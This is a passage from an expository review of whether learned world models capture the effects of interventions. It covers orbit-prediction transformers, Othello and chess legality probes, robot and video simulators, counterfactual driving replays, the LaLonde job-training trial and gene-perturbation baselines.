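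A network can produce an illegal turn because its map is wrong or because it tracks its position incorrectly on an accurate map. The turn is wrong for a planner either way, but the two faults need different remedies. In a version of the detour test that forced the least likely legal turns, strengthening the correct position signal raised the random-walk network's success rate from 63% to 72%. This would do little for the shortest-path network, because its position could be read reliably at only 13% of intersections.

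### Orbits without forces

Planetary orbits separate prediction from mechanism more sharply, because someone who has seen only undisturbed orbits can predict them well by either Johannes Kepler's method or Isaac Newton's. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

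Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to output the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to search for a simple formula that fit its answers.

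Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help, and the resulting formula made the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

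Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, even noisy ones. So the five formulas are good evidence that the network's force estimates were poor, but weaker evidence that it had learned five laws.

### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment is an example of a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in one way and not another. If a network has learned how a world works, it should build on the true states of that world when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. In a world with a finite number of states, it has four steps:

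1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
3. Have this copy label new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that bases its labels on the true states will give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. If the states differ, the labels should agree only by chance.

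One test world was a lattice, a line of up to five positions on which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The networks were also scored on whether they treated equal states alike, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a memory at each step, scored 0.78. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70, but a transformer with no earlier training on the game scored 0.71 after the same fine-tuning.

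The networks tended to group states by their legal next moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the Othello board, one network often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. Such a board is enough to predict the next move but not to work out who is winning.

The probe tests whether a network reuses the state in new tasks, not whether it predicts the effects of interventions. A network could represent a planet's position and velocity, use them in every new task, and still be wrong about what a rocket engine would do. Another could predict the engine's effect correctly but generalise badly from 100 random labels. Networks with better scores learned new tasks about the Othello board more successfully, so the probe is useful evidence about transfer.

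### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), attributes the missing force law to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated random representations for them, so it had to learn from data which bins were near each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of the coordinates from these representations had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances and forces.

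Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small prediction errors then built up quickly over a long forecast, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The force law appeared only after they also limited how many past positions the network could use.

| | Sees the last 2 positions | Sees the last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of force (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
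| Readout of the ellipse's shape (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | Higher | Lower |

The network represented forces, as Newton would, when given two positions, but fitted an ellipse, as Kepler would, when given a hundred. It predicted better with a hundred, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse's robustness to noise, since an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others.

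The reply's simulated world was simpler than the original one. All of its planets orbit the same sun, whereas the suns in the earlier experiment varied tenfold in mass. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving, but calculating how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls on it takes at least three. The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent force, but a context of two positions would not have been enough in the original experiment. A linear readout also shows only that the force can be decoded from inside the network, not that the network uses it to predict.

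### A planet gets a kick

The difference between the two methods matters once somebody intervenes. For example, suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circular orbit of radius 1, around a sun for which GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is also 1. Its period is 2π, or about 6.3. When it reaches the point (1, 0), a brief kick in its direction of travel raises its speed by 20%.

The planet's energy per unit of mass is v²/2 − GM/r. The kick raises it from −0.5 to 0.72 − 1 = −0.28. The new orbit is an ellipse with a semi-major axis (half its longest diameter) of 1/(2 × 0.28) = 1.79. Its period is 2π × 1.79^1.5 = 15.0. The planet now travels as far as 2.57 from the sun.

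If h is a short interval between observations, Newton's law gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position − h² × current position/r³.

Two positions are enough because they determine the velocity, and the current position determines the force. With h = 0.2, the interval Liu and colleagues used, the planet is at (1, 0) at the moment of the kick and at (0.9802, 0.2384) one step later. From these two points, the formula gives (0.922, 0.468) as the next position, which is correct to within 0.001. Without the kick, the planet would have been at (0.921, 0.389).

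The gap of 0.08 soon grows. By the time the old orbit would have brought the planet back to (1, 0), the planet is almost on the opposite side of the sun, at a distance of 2.5 from it. A curve fitted mainly to positions from before the kick will therefore be badly wrong. A hundred positions cover 20 units of time, so the most recent hundred still include some from the old circle for longer than the planet takes to complete its new orbit.

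A network with a long memory could in principle learn to ignore everything before a kick, but training on undisturbed orbits does not teach it to do so, because older positions are always informative there. The two-position network has an advantage because any two positions after the kick resemble its training data. Liu and colleagues trained on ellipses with semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and a wide range of shapes, which include the planet's new orbit. A longer history that starts on a circle and ends on an ellipse does not resemble that data. Their orbits did not include kicks, so this reasoning only predicts how their networks would respond.

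Both positions must date from the kick or later, because a pair that includes an earlier one implies the old speed. To predict the effect of a kick before carrying it out, a planner would have to represent the kick in the network's input. With a two-position network, it could replace the previous position with (0.980, −0.238), where the planet would have been if it had already been moving at the higher speed. For a network that takes a hundred positions from a single orbit, the planner would have to replace all the earlier positions with invented ones.

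As with the two hospital models, held-out accuracy would probably favour the wrong network for planning, here the one with the longer memory.

### How varied the actions need to be

The simplest lesson from the Manhattan and Othello experiments is to collect data with random actions. Beckmann and colleagues also judge the data to be the most important influence on how well their networks represented the map. But the shortest-path data already included nearly all the individual streets, each about 11,000 times on average, and lacked routes that continued after a wrong turn. Training data therefore have to cover the histories a planner will create, as well as each action in each place.

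Experiments with chess show that random training data are not always better. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks, half on random legal games and half on games between people or chess programs. The networks trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. The researchers then played each network against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves in some games.

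The network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, and in 67% of games against one that moved at random. For the network trained on 16 million human games, the rates were just under 40% and 11%. This seems to contradict the results from Othello, where the network trained on expert games was the fragile one.

This is partly because the human-game network's moves tend to lead to familiar positions. When each game began with 60 random moves, its failure rate rose to 86% against the hostile opponent and 50% against the random one. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network looks reliable because it concentrates its predictions on a few strong moves. A network trained on random games has to spread its predictions over all legal moves, which may leave a smaller margin between legal and illegal ones.

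The worlds also differ greatly in size. In the Manhattan random walks, the average street appeared about 450,000 times. Ten million random chess games reach only a tiny fraction of all possible positions, so the network must infer the rules from examples that rarely repeat. More data helped in every version of the chess experiment, but 10 million games were not nearly enough.

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) studies this kind of inference in worlds small enough to control completely. One has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, that undo each other. The training data contain 95% of all combinations of state and action, and the other 5% can be deduced from them. For example, if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 must lead back to state 2.

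Networks trained in the usual way, to predict each next state from the states and actions before it, were right on every combination of state and action in the training data but did no better than chance on combinations missing from it. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. Ordinary held-out sequences may contain only combinations seen in training, so a developer who wants to detect this failure has to withhold some combinations from training.

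The researchers then hid the intermediate states in the same sequences and changed nothing else, so the network had to predict where two actions would lead from the starting state alone. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose to at least 93%. It averaged 96% across worlds with three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order does not matter, and actions equivalent to two others in succession. Neither method learned that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start.

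The change also helped in a simulated house, where a network had to predict what an agent would see after a step. For unseen steps that followed from the rule that order does not matter, accuracy rose from 51% with the usual training to 93%. A method that only shifted the pixels of the current view scored 44%, so the usual training added little.

Longer chains of inference remained harder. When trained on two-action sequences, the network found 95% of the missing results that followed directly from the data, but only 49% of those that depended on another missing result and 15% of those that required one more step of inference. Training on four-action sequences raised the second figure from 49% to 95%. Detkov and Thomson improved the answers about untried actions without adding new actions to the data, but only in worlds where the missing answers followed from the rest.

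## Tests of learned simulators for video, robots and driving

No one has a complete set of rules for what happens in a kitchen or on a busy road, so researchers need a physics engine they can rewind or a real robot that can try again to find out what a simulator should have predicted for an action other than the one taken. Most published tests use neither, and instead compare the simulator's output with recordings or ask a judge whether it looks right.

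### How developers train and score simulators

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trains a typical simulator on videos of robots paired with the robots' commands. One network learns to compress each image into a small array of numbers and to rebuild the image from it. A second network then learns to predict the next array from recent arrays and commands. The simulator makes a long video, called a rollout, by adding each predicted array to its input and predicting again. Training rewards predictions that match the next recorded frame, so it never directly tests predictions for commands the robot did not receive.

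The usual scores measure how closely generated video matches real video. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares predicted and recorded frames pixel by pixel, while LPIPS compares them using features from an image-recognition network. Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistics of many generated videos with those of real ones, so a simulator can do well on it without predicting any particular video correctly. In other tests, people or vision-language models judge whether a video follows its instructions or obeys physics.

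*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges such tests on a ladder from L0 to L7. Its literature survey uses the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the test measures | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the video looks realistic | FVD |
| L1 | Whether it matches the recorded future | PSNR, LPIPS |
| L2 | Whether it fits the instruction | Ratings |
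| L3 | Whether it is physically plausible | Physics questions |
| L4 | Whether different actions have the right consequences | Error for alternative actions |
| L5 | Whether the model predicts rewards correctly | Reward accuracy |
| L6 | Whether it ranks policies correctly | Correlation with true success |
| L7 | Whether using it improves behaviour | Success rate |

Levels up to L3 assess the generated video, and L4 is often the first level at which tests include an intervention. Ten of the survey's 16 benchmarks stop at L3 or below. The survey also lists 20 papers on environment models and on training policies inside them. All 20 report the resulting policies' performance (L7), but only five test at L4. A policy's success also depends on the reward model, the optimiser and the choice of training data, so a better policy is weak evidence that the simulator predicted the effects of actions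 correctly.

Yu and colleagues accept the lower levels when the purpose is to generate video, but object when developers use such scores to support claims about planning. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "plausible" models from "controllable" ones, which also predict how interventions change the scene.

### Models that ignore their action input

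As mentioned earlier, a model can fit logged behaviour well while ignoring its action input. *AnyGoal* expresses the problem in an equation. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and let π be the behaviour policy. In the data, the next state then follows

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

If the expert takes one action 98% of the time in some state, this average is almost the same as T for that action. In Push-T, for example, an agent must push a T-shaped block to a target. Whenever the agent is far from the block, the expert moves towards it, so a model that ignores the action input can still correctly predict that the agent will approach the block.

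To test for this, *AnyGoal* takes models trained on expert behaviour in four simulated tasks and evaluates them on eight variants with the same physics but different goals. In one, Avoid-T, the agent must avoid the block. The positions, angles and actions in each variant lie within the range of the training data, and only their combinations are unfamiliar. Five of the models work from images. Three others receive the true state, such as the exact positions of the agent and the block, so their errors cannot come from misreading an image. The table shows how often a planner reached its goal with four of the image models and one of the true-state models.

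| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 71% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 74% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 17% |

On Avoid-T, the true-state model learned from the same expert as the image models and succeeded every time (last column). Much of the image models' trouble with this task must therefore come from how they represent unfamiliar scenes, or from how the planner uses those representations, even though the paper uses Avoid-T as its main illustration of a model that learned the expert's habits. Stack-T and Extract-Peg are better evidence of errors in the dynamics, because the true-state model also did much worse on them. Both tasks involve contact between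 objects, and the effect of a push depends on exactly where it lands.

Prediction error was a poor indicator of planning success even when the images stayed familiar. In a task where an agent walks between two rooms, DriftWorld's prediction error on new routes was about 1% of its error on the training task, yet its planning success fell from 90% to 73%.

*AnyGoal* also tests directly whether the model ignores actions. The researchers held the state fixed, gave LeWorldModel a range of actions, and measured how much its internal representation changed. It changed less in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as expected from the equation. But the researchers did not compare these changes with the true effects of the actions. When a wall blocks an agent's movement, different actions may have the same effect, and a correct model should then respond weakly too.

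### Comparing predicted and true responses

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, make that comparison. They run a simulated robot from some state, rewind it, change the first action slightly and run it again. Let Δ be the true difference between the two outcomes and Δ̂ the difference that the model predicts. Their action perturbation metric is

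AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

averaged over many cases, with more weight on those where the true response was large. A score of 0 is perfect. A model that ignores the change scores 1, and a model can do worse than that by predicting a large response in the wrong direction or one several times too big.

Suppose a robot is recorded pushing a cube 10 cm, and a slightly stronger push would have moved it 12 cm. A model that predicts 15 and 17 cm is wrong by 5 cm each time, but its AP is 0 because it gets the difference right. Another model that predicts 10 cm for both pushes has no error on the recorded push, but its AP is 1 because it predicts no difference.

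The experiment started from TD-MPC2, an existing world model for robot control. Gaggar and colleagues retrained only the part that predicts the next state and left the rest unchanged. They did this three times, with 100,000 interactions each time:

- The raster data covered the robot's workspace in a uniform grid.
- The imitation data came from an expert policy that performed the task.
- The noisy data came from the same kind of expert, with random noise added to each action.

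They then tested the three models on 34,400 changed actions in each of two tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. The raster model was generally the worst on both measures, probably because its data were spread too thinly. The table compares the other two models.

| Task and steps ahead | State error, imitation | State error, noisy | AP, imitation | AP, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
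| Push, 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Push, 5 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Push, 10 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Peg, 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Peg, 5 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Peg, 10 | 0.342 | 0.254 | 2.23 | 1.43 |

Gaggar and colleagues' main result is for predictions five steps ahead. They describe the two models' state errors as similar, but report that the noisy model predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% better on the push task and about 48% better on the peg task. (The rounded scores in the table give 14% and 46%.) On the peg task, the imitation model's predictions of this effect were less accurate than assuming the change had no effect.

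The one-step results for the peg are easier to interpret, because the two models have equal state errors but different AP scores. On the push task, the noisy model has the higher, and therefore worse, AP at both one step and ten. At ten steps it also has the lower state error, so a developer who chose by state error would pick the model that is worse at predicting the effect of a changed action. Adding noise to the expert's actions helps in most of these comparisons, but not all.

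None of the models could have scored 0, because the researchers had to use an imperfect linear readout to translate each model's internal state into positions. Even with perfect internal predictions, the five-step scores would have been 0.37 for the push and 0.19 for the peg. The metric also requires returning to exactly the same state twice, so for now it can only be used in simulation. It is not yet known whether a better AP leads to better planning.

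### Effects that the images hide

A model's weak response to an action is a fault only if the action's effect was visible. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) distinguishes model faults from invisible effects in small joint-embedding (JEPA-style) models, the kind covered by the identifiability theorems discussed earlier. The models receive images of a soft two-dimensional object pushed by a force. Subramanian copied the simulator's full state, applied two different commands from it, and traced the resulting difference from the object to the image to the model.

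The commands always moved the object differently, but after one step 41.5% of the image pairs were identical. The typical difference in position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. No model could learn from the images to tell these outcomes apart.

Subramanian then looked at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. For these, the median squared change in the prediction was 0.5% of the correct size in one trained model and 2.2% in another, or about 7% and 15% measured as distances. Both models responded much more strongly to changes in the encoded state. When Subramanian shifted the state by a matching amount and kept the action fixed, the squared change in the prediction was 190 times as large in the first model, and 53 times as large in the second, as when the action changed.

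Held-out error did not reliably distinguish models that received the action from models that did not. Subramanian trained four pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The model with the action had lower ten-step error in two pairs and higher error in the other two. Giving a model the wrong action when a new command began changed its one-step error by at most 0.04%.

The problem may be less severe outside this testbed. The testbed's commands have tiny effects that fade quickly, so training a network to use them barely improves its predictions. A robot arm that throws objects across a table would provide more to learn from. Subramanian ran the full comparison on only two trained models, measured the size of each response but not its direction, and did not test planning.

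### Pairs of prompts

Large video generators usually take their instructions as text. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests nine of them with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail. Both videos in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from a driving or robot-arm dataset. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the camera car, which accelerates aggressively in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. The prompts don't state which vehicle ends up in front, so the model has to predict it.

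Each of the 319 pairs varies one factor: surface friction, material, obstacles, or the location, force or timing of an action. A judge checks whether each video carries out the instruction, obeys physics and keeps the scene stable. It makes the same three checks on the two videos together, and also checks whether their endings differ as physics predicts.

| Model | Single-video checks | Paired checks | Correct difference in outcome |
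|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No model averaged above 52% on the four paired checks, and even that figure overstates how well the models handle interventions, because one check asks whether the two backgrounds match. A model that ignored the changed detail and produced the same video twice should pass that check every time and fail the other three, scoring 25%. The four open models, Cosmos-Predict2, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and CogVideoX1.5, average about 28%. The last column is therefore more informative about interventions, and its best score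 is 45.1%.

Most of the failures Cai and colleagues found were visible in a single video. Nine models and 319 prompt pairs gave 2,871 pairs of videos, and in about eight out of nine pairs at least one video had a visible fault of its own, often that it did not carry out the instruction. Cai and colleagues emphasise failures that single-video checks miss, such as two convincing braking videos that show the same stopping distance when the distances should differ. These were less common: of the 314 pairs that passed every single-video check, only 8.3% had the wrong outcome.

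The models did best when the changed detail was easy to see. On average, they got the outcome right for 40.4% of the pairs that varied force, 14.2% of those that varied friction and 7.4% of those that varied an object's mass, which a single frame does not show. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models have learned what dramatic events look like and respond less to hidden physical properties. Dramatic events are probably also more common in the training videos, which could explain the same results, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

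The judge was an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 421 samples that people had labelled, it agreed with them on 82.3% of decisions, almost as often as they agreed with each other (84.0%). That is high enough to trust the gap between the best models and the open ones, but the 0.8-point gap between first and second place is too small to mean much.

Raw agreement also makes a judge look more reliable than it is when most answers are the same. On average, the models got the outcome right in about 25% of pairs. If the labelled samples had a similar mix, a judge that always answered "wrong" would agree with people on this check about 75% of the time. The published agreement is an average over all the checks. A separate figure for outcomes would better show how reliable the judge is on the benchmark's most important column.

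### Replaying a recorded drive

The tests so far cover predictions of what would happen if someone took a given action. Developers of driving simulators often make a stronger claim, that their models can show what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had braked. This is a counterfactual question about one past episode.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that the usual method leaves out essential evidence. The model receives the video up to the moment of the decision, written H, and the alternative action a′. It does not receive the rest of the recording, F⁺. The two questions are

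- what would happen after a′, given H: P(Y | H, do(a′))
- what would have happened after a′ in this episode: P(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

Suppose a car emerges from a side street in one in five scenes that look like H. A perfect interventional model will then show a car emerging in a fifth of its videos. But in this episode the recording shows that a car did emerge, and it would still have emerged if the camera car had braked a moment earlier, so a correct replay with earlier braking has to include it every time.

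Pearl's method for such questions first infers the hidden facts of the episode from everything that happened, then changes the action, and then predicts the result with those facts held fixed. A model that receives only H and a′ skips the first step.

Zhang and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases from a driving simulator that can rerun the same scene with a different action. They scored each predicted video by how closely it resembled the true replay and a version of the scene without the event. The replay itself would score 1, the version without the event would score 0, and a video equally similar to both would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the network used to measure similarity.

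The researchers then supplied the missing evidence without retraining either model. They estimated the distance to everything in the recorded frames, redrew them from where the camera would have been, and let the model fill the gaps. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Almost all of the gain came from redrawing the frames, since the redrawn frames scored nearly the same before the model filled the gaps properly.

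Even a perfect interventional model would miss events that H does not reveal, so the unaided models' low scores are not evidence of confounding or of ignored actions. The study covers only the first second after the camera car changes course, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. Over a longer period, other vehicles would react to the camera car, so redrawing the recording would no longer be enough.

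*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on joint-embedding models, addresses the same problem for hidden disturbances. It proves that recorded outcomes cannot determine the answers to such questions, even with unlimited data, just as the recovery rates could not show whether treatment would have saved a particular patient.

The paper's remedy is to assume that the disturbance acts as a separate force, as a current does on a boat. The estimate for another action is then

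observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken.

If the model predicts that a boat heading east will travel 10 m east, and the boat also ends up 2 m north, the current explains the 2 m. The estimate for heading north instead is then 10 + 2 = 12 m north. When the assumption holds, the share of the disturbance's effect left unexplained shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving a short step cuts it to about a quarter.

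The formula fails when the disturbance scales the action. Suppose a model predicts that a motor will move an arm by the commanded distance, but the motor is worn and moves it only half as far. A command of 10 cm moves the arm 5 cm. For a command of 20 cm, the formula gives 5 + 20 − 10 = 15 cm, but the arm would actually move 10 cm. The formula can also fail when objects might collide, because a small change in the action may decide whether they touch.

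In four simulated environments, the correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The researchers also used it to search for an action that would have reached a goal, and found one in 35–69% of episodes, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but did not know how the episode had turned out. An agent choosing its next action does not yet know the outcome, so these methods are more useful for investigating an accident than for planning.

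### Errors that build up over a rollout

A simulator can also fail even if it predicts the effect of each action almost correctly. Each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next one, so small errors carry over. An error of 1 mm per step adds up to 10 cm after 100 steps. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total after 100 steps is about 2.6 m.

The *AnyGoal* results roughly separate this growth from errors in unfamiliar situations. On Push-T, the true-state model's mean squared error grew about 46-fold between its first prediction and its fifth. The model had trained on similar situations and actions, so this growth comes from accumulated error. On Stack-T, its first prediction had 476 times the error of its first prediction on Push-T, before any error could accumulate. Both ratios look large because the first-prediction error on Push-T was only 0.000005,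 but they show that the two kinds of error can occur separately.

The remedies also differ. Wang, Syed and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so that their network learns to predict from imperfect inputs like its own output. Adding noise also helped with the simulated orbits. Their simulator runs on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second, or over 9,000 consecutive predictions. But noise in past frames adds no information about actions that nobody tried. A rollout could stay sharp for ten minutes and still show a cup following the robot's hand even when the gripper had not closed.

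The two problems interact when a policy acts inside the simulator. A small error in one frame may change the policy's next action, and that action can lead to a situation the training data do not cover, where the next prediction is worse. Yu and colleagues report that many world models look strong when predicting from recorded histories but degrade sharply when a policy acts on the models' own output. A test that uses only recorded histories will not detect this degradation.

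### Ranking and training real robots

Despite these failures, some learned simulators are already useful for real robots. Wang and colleagues tested policies from several stages of training on several tasks, both in their simulator and on physical robots. Performance in the two settings correlated strongly. The tasks included grasping mugs, routing rope and sweeping piles of small objects, which are hard to model with an ordinary physics engine.

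This counts as evidence of interventional validity. Each policy chooses actions by its own rule, so running a new one is an intervention on the behaviour policy, and trials on the physical robot show its true effect. The evidence is weaker than accurate predictions would be, because a simulator can rank policies correctly while badly misestimating their success rates. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality and 50%, 40% and 30% in the simulator, the correlation is perfect although the estimates are 10 to 30 percentage points too low. Yu and colleagues add that the result depends on which policies are compared. Telling a barely trained policy from a fully trained one is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

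The training experiment is a more demanding test of the simulator. People steered the simulated robot by remote control and recorded demonstrations without using a real one. Wang and colleagues then trained four kinds of policy on mixtures of simulated and real demonstrations, from all simulated to all real, keeping the total amount constant. On physical robots, the policies performed about equally well whatever the mixture. If the simulator had often shown success for grasps that would fail on a real robot, policies trained only on simulated demonstrations should have learned grasps that do not work.

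The training data may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues describe them as play data, in which the robot interacts with objects without always pursuing a goal. Such data include slips and odd movements that an expert would avoid. The human operators also had ordinary goals and no reason to look for flaws in the simulator. A planner tends to find such flaws, so success with human demonstrations does not guarantee that the simulator is safe to plan with.

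## Scientific models compared with real experiments

Researchers can return a simulated robot to an earlier state and try a different action, but they can't do this with a labour market or a living cell. Economists and biologists instead run an experiment on some people or cells and compare the result with a model's prediction. Climate scientists can't run controlled experiments on the whole planet, so they often use a trusted physical simulator instead.

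### A job-training trial

In the mid-1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work gave up to 12 months of training to randomly chosen people with very poor job prospects. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used this trial to test the methods economists used when they had no trial. He replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, whose data contained no intervention, and estimated the effect of training on 1978 earnings. He then judged the estimates against the trial's result, which he treated as correct.

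Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review LaLonde's results and the dispute that followed. With the randomised control group, all seven of his regression methods estimated the effect of training on earnings at around $851 for women and $886 for men. With comparison groups drawn from surveys, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Goodness-of-fit tests did little to identify the methods that agreed with the trial.

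In 1975, before the training, the men in the trial earned about $3,000, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. A raw comparison of these earnings would therefore have shown a false loss of more than $10,000 from the training.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came to the opposite conclusion. They limited their analysis to men whose 1974 earnings were also recorded, and compared them only with similar survey respondents. Their estimate was close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for these men. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reports an estimate of $1,571 from another method, which reweights the survey respondents until they resemble the trainees. But the trial's 95% interval runs from $479 to $3,110, so the trial is of limited use for deciding which estimate is best.

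Imbens and Xu fix the missing support by comparing only people who have counterparts in the other group, and find that modern methods then largely agree with each other. They check for confounding with a placebo test, which estimates the effect of training on something it could not have changed, such as earnings before it began. The estimate should be zero, but with the survey data it generally isn't. People who look alike in these records probably still differ in ways that affect their earnings, so the close match with the trial may be partly luck.

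### What a gene perturbation experiment measures

Cell biologists have an advantage because much of their training data comes from interventions. In Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to weaken, strengthen or disable a chosen gene in each cell. They then count the cell's RNA molecules from thousands of genes to estimate how active each gene is. Control cells receive a version of the tool that targets no gene. To estimate the effect of a perturbation, researchers subtract the average RNA profile of the control cells from that of the cells with the perturbation.

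Cells receive perturbations largely by chance, so confounding is a smaller concern than missing support. Support is missing because humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and a drug or gene can act differently in each type of cell. The measurements are also noisy. More than 90% of the entries in a typical table of counts are zeros, according to *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), partly because the method captures only a small share of each cell's RNA.

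Several groups have tried to fill the gaps with foundation models, which are large networks first trained on millions of cells, most of them unperturbed. They hope that a network that has learned which genes are active together in unperturbed cells can predict the effect of changing one of those genes.

### Deep models against simple arithmetic

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their first dataset came from K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, in which an earlier team had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

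The main baseline simply adds the two single effects on a logarithmic scale:

predicted profile for A and B = profile for A + profile for B − control profile.

If activating A doubles the RNA from some gene and activating B triples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will increase it sixfold. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline on the 1,000 most active genes, even though the baseline uses no data on pairs. Other metrics and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

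Adding single-gene effects cannot predict interactions, where a pair of genes has a different effect from that sum, so the deep models could have outperformed addition here. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that predicts no change from the control cells. That baseline implies an interaction wherever the sum of the single effects is large, which is often right because many real interactions dampen the combined effect. The deep models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom correct when they did.

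For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction whatever the perturbation, much as some robot simulators barely respond to their action input. Such a model does not help researchers choose between perturbations, even if its predictions closely resemble real cells.

The second test asked about single genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data. It used three datasets, from K562 and another human cell line, RPE1. One baseline always predicted the average of the training perturbations. The other was a linear model,

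Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y holds the expression profiles, G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, W links the two, and b is the average profile. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then added information from other sources to the linear model. Gene descriptions that foundation models had learned from large collections of cells helped only slightly more than random ones. Descriptions of the perturbations taken from experiments in the other cell line helped much more consistently, and the linear model that used them outperformed everything else. In this test, a modest amount of interventional data from a different cell line improved predictions more than observational data from millions of cells.

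The study used only four datasets, and the researchers did not remove perturbations that may have failed to affect their own target gene. If a knockdown did not work in the laboratory, the test would penalise a model for correctly predicting the effect of a successful knockdown. The researchers did ask the models' developers to review their code, so simple misuse of the models is a less likely explanation for the results.

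### What the scores reward

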